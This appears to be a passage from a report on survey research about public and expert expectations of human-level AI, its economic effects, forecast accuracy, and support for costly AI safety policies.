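AI researchers' forecasts also depend on wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, discusses a large 2023 survey of researchers. They gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of full automation of labour only by 2116. Since jobs consist of tasks, these dates should be close together, yet they are 69 years apart. Swedish respondents might likewise have seemed much less doubtful if they had read about tasks rather than occupations.

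People also become more cautious when they consider specific kinds of work. In YouGov's poll, 33% thought that in ten years AI would be at least as good as professionals at running a business, compared with 29% who thought it already was. For judging court cases, the share rose from 20% now to 26% in ten years, and for performing surgery from 27% to 34%. The share for creating software was almost unchanged (54% now and 55% in ten years), and for translation it fell slightly. Human-level AI would have to match people at nearly everything on YouGov's list. The answers therefore suggest that at most about a third of Americans expect it by 2036, although around a fifth were unsure about each task.

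That is hard to reconcile with the finding, six months earlier, that half of Americans expected expert-level AI within two years. Some people may have taken "expert-level AI" to mean a chatbot that already answers medical and legal questions, but pictured a real courtroom when they read about judging cases. The broad label probably makes expectations look earlier than they are, while the list may make them look later, since many respondents seem to have rated AI's present abilities and then given nearly the same answer for 2036.

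### "Never", "already" and "not sure"

The number of people who say "never" depends on how researchers offer that answer. Before seeing any dates, the Swedish respondents had to decide whether human-level AI would ever happen. In the AIMS survey, respondents could type a number of years straight away.

Anthis and colleagues used both approaches to ask about sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences. When asked whether AI could ever be sentient, 38% of respondents said yes, 24% said no and 38% were not sure. But when they had to guess the number of years, without a "not sure" option, only 10% said "never", and the rest gave a number or said that sentient AI already existed. More than half of the sample therefore seems to have given a date for something they doubted or had no view on. The same thing probably happened with human-level AI, so the median of five years may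 largely reflect guesses by people who would have preferred not to answer.

How researchers treat "never" answers can also determine whether the public appears sceptical or appears to expect upheaval within a generation. If "never" is counted as the latest possible date, the median Swede expects that AI will never be able to do all jobs. If Fors Connolly and colleagues had excluded these answers, as the AIMS team did, the median would have been 11 to 15 years, or between 2035 and 2039.

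Excluding people who answered "never" explains much less of why the American dates are early. If 10% of AIMS respondents gave that answer for human-level AI too, including them would make the median only slightly later, because the other 90% would have named a date.

People at the other end say that the technology already exists. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* found that the share of Americans who consider AI better at thinking than humans was 4 points higher than the share who consider it worse. In AIMS, 20% said that sentient AI was already here. These people count toward a median as having the earliest expectations, but they may expect very little to change. Someone who thinks human-level AI arrived with ChatGPT has seen life carry on much as before and may reasonably conclude that it isn't especially dangerous.

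The Future of Life Institute's survey also offered "already exists" as an answer. If the 49% includes people who chose it, fewer than 49% of Americans expected human-level AI to arrive in the next two years. Studies of willingness to pay should separate people who gave this answer from those who expect human-level AI next year, because someone who thinks the danger has already passed is unlikely to see it as near.

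### Question formats, averages and samples

Survey researchers can name a year and ask for a probability, as Zhang and Dafoe did, or name a probability and ask for a year. The two formats produce different forecasts, even from specialists. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, gave AI researchers one format or the other in a 2019 survey. Timelines were 57% shorter among those asked for a year than among those asked for a probability. A forecast of 40 years from the probability question would correspond to about 17 years from the year question.

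Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, used both formats in May 2024 with 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers. Their subject was AI that can perceive and feel, which is a separate matter from human-level AI because a machine might do every job without feeling anything. But the difficulties people had with the questions are probably much the same. These were the public's median answers:

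| Format | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year given, respondents chose a probability | 5% in 2024 | 30% by 2034 | 60% by 2100 |
| Probability given, respondents chose a year | 10% by 2030 | 50% by 2050 | 90% by 2075 |

The two question formats gave inconsistent answers for later dates. Respondents who had to choose years thought there was a 90% chance that AI would have subjective experience by 2075, while those who gave probabilities for set years thought there was only a 60% chance by 2100. The people choosing years could not answer "never". When the researchers asked separately for the chance that AI would never have subjective experience, the median member of the public said 25%. A person who believes that cannot name any year by which the chance reaches 90%, so asking for years pushed many people into an answer that contradicted their own view.

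The formats agree better on the middle of the range. Dreksler and colleagues fitted a full probability curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the formats in the date at which the chance reached 50%. So the 50% date is probably safer to use than the 90% date in a survey of the public.

The choice of average can change the result by more than a century. In the same survey, the public's median year for a 50% chance was 2050, but the mean was 2179. A few extremely late answers can cause this gap. If nine people say 2050 and one says 3340, the median is 2050 and the mean is 2179. The median better summarizes a typical view, but it hides answers like 3340, which more or less mean "never".

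Differences in sampling explain less of the gap between the American and Swedish results. 49% of Americans expected expert-level AI within two years, while only 5% of Swedes expected AI that could do all jobs within five, and this gap is far larger than the errors Pew found in opt-in samples. Careless respondents may widen it a little if they pick the first option on a list that starts with "already exists". Rapid progress between 2024 and 2025 is not a good explanation either, because the AIMS respondents gave equally early dates in 2023. Swedes may really be more sceptical than Americans, but nobody can tell by how much until researchers ask people in both countries the same question.

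### The public, AI researchers and superforecasters

In 2018, the American public expected human-level AI to arrive decades earlier than AI researchers did. When Zhang and Dafoe combined all the answers in the Centre for the Governance of AI's survey, the public gave a 50% chance of its arriving by 2026. Researchers surveyed in 2016 had given the same chance by 2061. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that the researchers' stricter definition explained so large a gap, citing a pilot survey in which the public also gave early dates under a different definition. But that definition, AI with the intelligence of an average human being, was still much looser than the researchers', so the pilot does not rule out that explanation.

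The 2019 survey provided better evidence because Zhang and colleagues gave AI researchers a definition very close to the one the public had seen, in which machines do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. The researchers gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2060. That was hardly earlier than the forecast under the stricter definition, so the public did expect human-level AI more than 30 years sooner than researchers did.

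Specialists' forecasts have since moved closer to the public's. Sarma and colleagues report that the year by which researchers saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. Prediction markets, and models that extrapolate from growth in computing power, now point to the 2030s. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. An American who expected expert-level AI within two years would have been far outside informed opinion in 2018, but by 2026 some well-informed people would have agreed with her.

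The experts in LEAP are more cautious, partly because the Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI strictly. The AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a human. Most of the panel must also agree that it exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters gave the same probability and, on the same condition, expected it in 2047.

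Those 50% dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100. An expert who gave the median answers would see a 0.8 × 50% = 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 0.8 × 75% = 60% chance by 2065. The chance reaches 50% about halfway between, around 2057. The gap between these experts and the American public is wider than the gap between the published medians.

The public often expects narrower milestones later than experts do. It expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks seven years later than the experts did and nine years later than the superforecasters did. But the three groups gave similar forecasts for the end of 2026. The public expected AI to reach 80% success on tasks of 3 hours, compared with 3.4 hours for the experts and 3.5 hours for the superforecasters. When the survey began, the best model could manage tasks of about 1.5 hours.

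The public's two answers are hard to reconcile. They imply that AI would add 1.5 hours in about eight months and then need another decade to add five more. Even at a steady 1.5 hours every eight months, AI would add those five hours in a little over two years, by around early 2029. The typical member of the public probably answered each question separately, without a rate of progress in mind.

For AI with subjective experience, the public and researchers gave the same median year, 2050. They differed more on whether it would happen at all. The median researcher put the chance that it never would at 10%, compared with the public's 25%. The Swedes' doubts about AI doing every job also seem less unusual given that researchers' date for full automation was 2116. The public tends to give earlier dates than specialists for broad, loosely defined kinds of AI, and later or similar dates for more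 specific ones.

### Who expects human-level AI early

Demographic differences in expected dates are small. Among the Swedes who expected AI to do all jobs, neither education nor sex correlated significantly with the date they chose. In the AIMS survey, more than a quarter of every group that Anthis and colleagues compared said that sentient AI already existed or would exist within a year.

People with technical degrees tend to expect human-level AI somewhat later. In the Centre for the Governance of AI's survey, the median respondent with a degree in computer science or engineering gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028, close to the 54% among other respondents. The gap was wider for 2068, at 73% compared with 88%. Only 195 respondents had such a degree, so the exact difference is uncertain, but it is in the same direction as the difference between researchers and the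 public.

Older people expect advanced AI slightly sooner than younger people do, if there is any difference. In Sweden, the correlation between age and the expected date was −0.19 for uncontrollable superintelligence and −0.13 for mass unemployment caused by AI. For AI that can do all jobs, it was −0.12 and not significant. Age accounts for less than 4% of the variation in expected dates in each case.

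Bryson Gillette's American figures show whether people expect expert-level AI to be developed at all, not how soon. Overall, 75% thought it would be developed, 15% thought something would prevent it, and 10% were not sure. The share who expected it was 79% among people aged 55 and over and 72% among younger adults. It was 80% among college graduates and 72% among others, and 76% among men and 72% among women. The largest of these gaps was by income, with 82% in households earning at least $100,000 and 67% in those earning under $50,000.

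Evidence about people who use AI a lot is thinner, and most of it concerns knowledge of AI rather than use. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do, and 86% of high scorers expected expert-level AI, compared with 59% of low scorers. Low scorers were also more likely than average never to have used AI tools. But part of the gap in expectations is inevitable, because someone who underestimates present AI gets a low score and is also less inclined to believe that much better AI is coming.

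Among Americans who rated their knowledge of AI as advanced or expert, 71% thought that expert-level AI would be developed, compared with 78% of those who reported a working knowledge. In Sweden, people who rated their knowledge more highly expected uncontrollable superintelligence slightly later (a correlation of 0.14). Familiarity with AI may make people more certain that it will keep improving without making them expect its most dramatic forms sooner.

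If age, sex and education hardly predict when people expect human-level AI, they cannot account for much of any correlation between expected dates and policy views. Income could confound the link with willingness to pay, because it is associated with believing that expert-level AI will be developed and also affects how much people can afford to pay.

### How many expect it in their lifetimes

None of these surveys included a question on whether people expected human-level AI in their own lifetimes, so the share who do has to be estimated. The average American adult is in her late forties and can expect to live until the late 2050s. Two polls by Public First, a research company, have the closest time horizon. In the first, 56% of Americans expected AI to reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s, and a year later 55% did.

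Other American results are compatible with a majority. In YouGov's poll, 54% thought that AI was already more intelligent than people or was at least somewhat likely to become so, which is about two-thirds of respondents excluding those who were unsure. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 75% thought that expert-level AI would be developed, and most of them expected it soon. At least three-quarters of respondents to the 2018 survey thought there was a 70% or greater chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2068.

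It seems likely that between half and two-thirds of American adults expect to live to see AI that is about as intelligent as people, including those who think it already exists. This estimate is uncertain, and a change in question wording could easily move it by 15 points. If human-level AI means AI that can do every job, including physical ones, the best available figure is from Sweden, where about a quarter of respondents expect it within 20 years. There is no comparable figure for the United States.

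Fewer people are very confident of this. In YouGov's poll, only 30% said that AI was already more intelligent than people or very likely to become so, and a third of those said it already was. That leaves about one American in five who thought AI had not yet overtaken people but very likely would, and they did not have to say when.

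## Surveys of how large a change people expect, and how accurate their forecasts have been

People who expect human-level AI soon may not expect it to change much. In surveys, the public has typically forecast economic growth close to today's and expected AI's effect on society by 2040 to be only slightly greater than the credit card's. People with these expectations have much less reason to pay for protection, even if they expect the technology next year.

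### The Technological Richter Scale

The American forecaster Nate Silver devised the Technological Richter Scale to rank technologies by their overall effect on society. The credit card, a "technology of the decade", is at level 7. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Transformative AI would be at about level 9.

LEAP participants say how likely AI is to reach each level by 2040, and their expected level is the average of the levels weighted by these probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked the question in summer 2025 and repeated it in April and May 2026. The public's mean rose from 7.18 to 7.25, a change small enough to be noise. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. New recruits cannot explain these increases, because the expert and superforecaster figures cover the same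 264 people both times.

Even the experts thought transformative AI by 2040 was less likely than not. On average, they gave level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. They were more confident than the public that AI would reach at least level 8. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics, puts that gap at 30 percentage points.

People with the same mean level can differ in the beliefs that matter most for willingness to pay. Suppose one person gives a 70% chance to level 7 and 30% to level 8, while another gives 90% to level 7 and 10% to level 10, the biggest change since humans appeared. Both have a mean of 7.3, but the second person might pay a lot to make a level 10 change go well.

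### Fast AI progress and ordinary growth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that people separate the pace of AI from its effects, since it asked the same people about both. It surveyed 401 members of the American public from an online panel between October 2025 and February 2026, along with economists, AI specialists and superforecasters.

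Participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. On average, the public gave the slow and moderate scenarios a 41% chance each and the rapid scenario 18%. Economists gave the rapid scenario 14%.

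The public's economic forecasts were far less dramatic. The table gives the median forecasts of annual economic growth, averaged over five years, and of the share of adults who work or are looking for work.

| | Latest figure (2025) | 2030 | 2030 if progress is rapid | 2050 | 2050 if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, public | 2.4% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| GDP growth, economists | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
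| Labour force participation, public | 62.6% | 62.0% | 60.6% | 60.0% | 57.7% |
| Labour force participation, economists | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |

The economists said they expected so little because electricity and the personal computer took decades to raise productivity, and because an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of power and chips could hold growth back. Members of the public may have reasoned the same way, or they may have repeated the historical figures shown with each question. Their median growth forecast for 2030 is the same as the latest of those figures.

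If these forecasts are sincere, hardly anyone should refuse to pay for later benefits because they expect AI to make people rich. In the earlier Ramsey example, with time preference of 1% and θ of 2, $100 in 20 years is worth about $31 today if growth is 2.4% and $27 if growth is 2.8%. The public expects growth of 4.5% in 2050 if progress is rapid, and even at that rate the $100 is worth $14, compared with $1.50 at 10% growth.

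Many people supported expensive programmes even though the public's forecasts were modest. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that 57% of the public supported a government job guarantee and 48% a universal basic income. Economists expected more people to leave the workforce than the public did, but only 14% of them supported the job guarantee and 37% the basic income. Views about work and welfare unrelated to AI probably explain much of this support.

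### The dispute over LEAP's scenario question

LEAP's first survey used the same three scenarios. In November 2025, critics objected to both the options and the way the institute had reported the answers. They thought the "slow" scenario already required a lot of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher. Anyone who expected less had no lower option, and the label may have made large advances look like the minimum. One of the report's authors replied that participants only had to choose the best match, and that some of them believed the slow scenario had already come true. The institute agreed to make the "best match" wording clear in its results.

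The other objection was that LEAP had asked what percentage of its panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, but the report presented the answers as the probability of each scenario. These can be very different. Suppose a participant sees a 30% chance of rapid progress, and thinks that 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and 10% would if it did not. She could reasonably answer with her probability of rapid progress (30%), the average share she expects (0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10% = 34%), or the most likely share (10%).

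The institute defended asking participants to forecast a panel's votes, arguing that votes can be counted, while people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. But in December 2025 it corrected the report, which had said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. The new version says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". The correction could not establish which of these two questions participants had answered. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and members of the public probably misread it more often.

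Karger and colleagues did ask for probabilities, but they still asked which scenario a panel of experts would consider the best match, and they kept the demanding "slow" option. The 59% probability that the public gave to moderate or rapid progress is therefore weak evidence that people expect AI to do five-day software jobs by 2030.

### Jobs and daily life

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, and found that 64% expected fewer jobs and 5% expected more. Among AI experts, 39% expected fewer and 19% expected more.

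"Fewer jobs" could mean mass unemployment or a slight decline, and the answers to Karger and colleagues' survey suggest something closer to a slight decline. With today's adult population of 270 million, a fall in labour force participation from 62.6% to 60% by 2050 would mean about 7 million fewer people in the labour force, some of whom would leave because of age.

Few people seem to expect AI to make up for lost jobs by greatly increasing output. Only 17% of the public told the Pew Research Center that AI was extremely or very likely to make people more productive, compared with 74% of experts. Someone who expects fewer jobs and no economic boom is like the accountant who expects to get poorer, and she has good reason to value policies that pay her later.

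Answers about whether the change will be good depend heavily on who is asked and how. In Pew's survey, 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, 35% expected a negative one, a third chose "equally positive and negative", and 16% were not sure. In spring 2026, 42% of LEAP's public participants expected a positive effect over the same period. Opinion may have improved between the two surveys, but people who regularly fill in forecasting surveys about AI are probably also keener on it than most.

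People seem to expect much greater upheaval in surveys about daily life, but respondents appear to mean much less by "profoundly change" than researchers mean by "transformative". The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025. Stanford HAI reports that 67% agreed that AI would "profoundly change" their daily lives within three to five years. In China and several Southeast Asian countries, more than 80% agreed. But 53% said that AI had already done so in the past three to five years, when most people gained a chatbot and better search results.

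### Other people's jobs and one's own

People worry less about their own jobs than about jobs in general. In the Ipsos survey, 56% of respondents across all 30 countries said AI was not likely to replace their current job within five years, and only 11% said it was very likely. Yet 67% of Americans expected AI to eliminate jobs rather than create them, though this is hard to compare with the 30-country result. Two questions about the next five years offer a better comparison, and on these, respondents in North America and Europe were more hopeful that AI would improve their own jobs than that it would improve the job market.

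This gap could reflect accurate beliefs. If AI eliminates one job in ten, nine workers in ten are right to think that theirs is safe. People are too optimistic about themselves only if the average risk they see to their own jobs is lower than the share of jobs they expect to disappear. If "very likely" means an 80% chance, "somewhat likely" 40% and "not likely" 5%, the Ipsos answers imply an average risk of more than 20% within five years, which is far more disruption than the public predicted in the study by Karger and colleagues. To find out whether people think their own jobs are safer than average, researchers would have to ask the same respondents about both their own risk and the share of jobs they expect to disappear.

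The gap may still affect willingness to pay. A worker who expects only strangers to lose their jobs has no selfish reason to pay for retraining or unemployment insurance, even if she expects AI to arrive soon.

### The next 50 years, as people saw them in 2014

Americans expected impressive technology long before ChatGPT, and most of them looked forward to it. The Pew Research Center's *U.S. Views of Technology and the Future* (2014) surveyed 1,001 adults by telephone in February 2014 about the next half-century. It found that 59% thought technological change would make people's lives mostly better, and 30% mostly worse. The 59% is far higher than the 17% who expected good effects from AI ten years later, but the 2014 question was about technology in general.

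The same people disliked most of the specific changes that seemed close. 65% thought it would be a change for the worse if robots became the main carers for old and sick people, and 63% objected to private drones in most American airspace. Only a third of those who were optimistic about technology overall welcomed robot carers. The interviewers had deliberately chosen controversial examples, so these results don't necessarily mean that people turn against a technology as it gets closer.

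In 2014, 81% expected laboratories to grow custom organs for transplant by 2064, 51% expected computers to make art as good as people's, and 39% expected scientists to teleport objects. College graduates were more doubtful about art, and 59% of them said it would not happen. The public seems to have underestimated progress in software, since within about ten years computers were producing pictures and songs that many people could not tell from human work, although few would call them great art. It also seems to have overestimated progress in physics, as there is still no sign of teleportation.

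### How accurate the forecasts have been

Few of the public's forecasts about AI can be checked yet, and those that can were wrong, some predicting progress too early and others too late. In mid-2023, the median AIMS respondent expected AGI in two years, but it had not arrived by mid-2025. On narrower questions, the public has mostly underestimated the speed of progress. LEAP's public participants expected AI to manage three-hour software tasks by the end of 2026, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

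In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but AI scored 94% by September.

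Specialists have also underestimated AI progress for years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from late 2025 in which the median expert expected the best score on a set of 15 hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% in 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, solving five problems. With so few problems, luck may have played a part, but experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks.

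The public forecast better than the experts on at least one important question. Stanford HAI found that the public put a higher probability than the experts on AI solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, by 2030. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one in September 2026. Todd notes that the median forecast for such a result was about 2054 in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. The public may not deserve much credit, since people who know little about mathematics have no particular reason to think these problems are harder than others.

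Some forecasts have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looks at a survey whose median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%. The same survey's forecasts were too low by about 13 points on a computer-use test and by 20 points on a cybersecurity test.

Scoring forecasts early also tends to make forecasters look too cautious. A prediction that AI will reach a given score by 2030 can turn out to be too slow as early as 2026, if AI has already reached that score, but it can't turn out to be too fast until 2030. This bias has little effect on forecasts for the end of 2026, which Todd mostly relies on, but a large effect on longer-term ones.

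Forecasts of small economic effects have been much more accurate. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't. A member of the public who predicted slow progress and little economic change in 2025 was wrong about the progress but has so far been right about the economy. She might reasonably conclude that AI can improve very quickly without affecting her much, and feel no more urgency than before.

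### Why a forecast may not be a belief

People lose nothing by giving a wrong forecast in a survey. Karger and colleagues paid members of the public a flat $30, later $40, and offered twenty $100 prizes for the best written explanations, but paid nothing extra for accuracy. They also asked participants to reconsider forecasts that contradicted one another, and discarded some of those that stayed inconsistent. The public's median growth forecasts come from only 261 of the 401 people. Such checks probably produce better forecasts, but they also make the answers less likely to match what people believed before the survey.

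People can answer a survey about the future without connecting their forecast to their own lives, as they would have to do to act on it. Someone can say that AI will replace most accountants by 2030 and enrol in an accounting course the same week. She may doubt her answer, expect to be an exception, or not have considered the forecast alongside her career plans. Researchers could learn more by also asking how confident respondents are, whether they had considered the question before, and what they have done differently because of their forecasts.

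Some survey answers change so much with the wording that people could not be acting on them consistently. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents gave a percentage. When they gave odds of "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. At $10 million per life, eliminating a 5% risk of death is worth $500,000 to a person, while eliminating a 1 in 15 million risk is worth 67 cents.

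## What costs people say they would accept for safer AI

Large majorities of Americans say in polls that they want AI companies to slow down or obey stricter rules. Support stays high when the question mentions slower progress or losing ground to China. But these polls barely cover taxes, prices or lost income, so they show much more clearly that people prefer caution than that they would pay for it. Several surveys cover both AI timelines and policy, but their main publications report the two sets of answers separately.

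### Polls that name no cost

Many pollsters simply ask whether AI is developing too fast. In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel. Of these, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% said "too quickly" and 2% said "too slowly", and YouGov got the same two figures in another poll.

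Opinion has probably moved towards caution since 2023, but perhaps by only 5 points. Among people who gave an opinion, the share who said "too fast" was 60% in the Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey and between 65% and 75% in the three newer polls. The rise looks steeper when uncertain respondents are included, because they made up 19% of the AIMS sample and only 49% of the whole sample said "too fast", while nearly everybody in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three speeds.

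Support for specific measures has been high. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 69% supported a six-month pause on AI development, 63% supported a ban on AGI smarter than humans, and 64% supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train such systems. In the Future of Life Institute's survey in autumn 2025, 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. The same share thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, or should never be developed, and 57% took a similar view of expert-level AI.

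Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

People who think AI is moving too fast probably see a slower pace as the benefit of a pause rather than a drawback.

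### Slower progress and falling behind China

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (The Daily Beast, 2025) describes another 2025 poll, in which 77% said that companies should get AI right even if progress is slower.

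Other pollsters have asked voters to weigh AI safety against competition with China. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, about 80% favoured a careful approach to manage the risks of AI, and about 20% preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Change Research, a polling company, asked about the trade-off more directly in an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters. Most wanted stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead in AI to China (Swartz 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Republicans were less keen than other voters, but more of them supported stricter rules than opposed them.

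| Cost named | Source | Date | In favour of caution | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ortutay and Sanders | September 2026 | 64% say AI is developing too fast | 8% say too slowly |
| None | Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025 | 73% want strong regulation | 12% oppose it |
| Slower progress | Vigers and Lall | 2025 | 80% would keep safety rules | 9% prefer speed |
| Slower progress | The Daily Beast | 2025 | 77% want companies to get AI right | 23% prefer speed |
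| Falling behind China | Balara | December 2025 | About 80% want a careful approach | About 20% prefer speed |
| Falling behind China | Swartz | April 2026 | A majority want stricter rules | A minority |

Support seems to rise when the question names a cost, but the cost is unlikely to be the reason. A person with mild doubts about AI could tell AP-NORC that its speed was "about right", but had to choose between caution and speed in the Fox News poll. In Gallup's question, respondents who chose speed had to accept weaker rules on safety and data security. Isolating the effect of a cost would take a survey experiment in which only one group reads about it.

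Asking people to risk falling behind China is a stricter test of their support for safer AI than asking them to accept slower progress, because many want their country to lead. In the Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. They may not want this very much, though. About 80% of AP-NORC's respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting innovation and slightly fewer of competing with China.

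### How the alternative changes support for a ban

Support for a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June survey of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

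The ban lost two-thirds of its support when voters could choose a milder form of protection. Support for a ban on local data centres fell less, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative was data centres with safety rules and job protections such as retraining.

Some supporters of the bans in the AIMS survey probably also wanted some kind of control and saw no milder option. If advanced AI would bring better medicines, the public would give up more under a ban than under safety standards, and voters who switch to standards are choosing the smaller sacrifice. They may also have thought standards would work just as well. The question described standards that would stop people from using AI to make bioweapons and stop AI from evading human control, so voters had little reason to give up more for a ban.

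Arguments against regulation seem to sway people less than a good alternative does. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) surveyed 1,202 adults about five proposals in Congress to regulate AI. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation might harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five proposals.

An earlier AI Policy Institute poll, which the Sentience Institute cites, found that 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. When the question was more detailed, 15% wanted to speed it up and 72% still wanted to slow it down. The extra detail apparently persuaded people who had no firm view.

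### Lost growth, taxes and prices

None of these polls told respondents that safer AI would make them poorer. Most of AP-NORC's respondents called economic growth a highly important goal for AI policy, but they rated each goal separately, so the same person could call both growth and human control very important. Making them choose between the two would be informative, because more people seem to care strongly about growth than about competing with China.

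None of the poll questions included a sum of money either. Jones's estimates of justified spending are based on the value US policymakers put on a life, not on what people say they would pay for safer AI.

Gallup's question named no price, so the 80% support it found could reflect very different levels of willingness to pay. If supporters' maximum payments were spread evenly between $0 and $1,000 a year, support would fall to 40% at $500. If half of supporters would pay no more than $20 a year, support would fall to 40% just above $20. A pollster could distinguish these cases by asking random groups about the same safety law at different yearly prices.

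### Agreement bias

Respondents who agree with almost any statement inflate support for whatever a poll proposes. In the AIMS survey, 71% agreed that they supported government regulation that slows AI development, and 37% agreed that they opposed it. If both figures cover the same people, at least 8% agreed with both statements. Removing them leaves at most 63% in support and 29% in opposition, still a majority of about two to one.

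In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, but only 21% chose the temporary ban over safety standards. The proposals differ, because the ban would apply to anything more powerful than today's systems, but many people who agreed with the first statement evidently did not think a halt was the best policy.

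### Low salience

People may also support a policy on a subject they hardly think about. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) surveyed 2,444 American adults from an opt-in panel in April 2023 for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. After adjusting the results to match the population, they estimated that 51% of adults would support a pause on certain kinds of AI research and 25% would oppose it.

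Most respondents (72%) worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war. Elsey and Moss caution that such surveys may collect "pseudo-opinions" on a complicated topic that is new to most people.

In the December 2025 Fox News poll, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points from two years earlier. By May 2026, 77% of voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

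The Fox News figures imply that 56% of respondents were very worried about AI in late 2023, twice the 28% who had told Elsey and Moss that spring that they worried at least a fair amount. Much of that gap probably comes from the phrase "in their daily lives" in Elsey and Moss's question. A person can tell a pollster that AI is very worrying but rarely think about it, and she may object once a safety law raises her bills.

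### Sponsors and their replies

Organisations with a stake in AI policy, including the Future of Life Institute, paid for several of the polls. In *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, the journalist Rachyl Jones (2026) describes a poll commissioned by a coalition of artists' organisations whose members could lose work to AI.

The Institute for Family Studies surveyed almost 6,200 Americans and found that 62% thought states should be free to regulate AI. Before the survey, the institute had publicly opposed federal laws that would stop states from doing so. In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) say they worded every question as neutrally as possible, and they cite respondents who complained that the survey favoured the AI industry. These complaints are weak evidence of neutrality, because people who write comments at the end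 of a survey tend to have unusually strong views.

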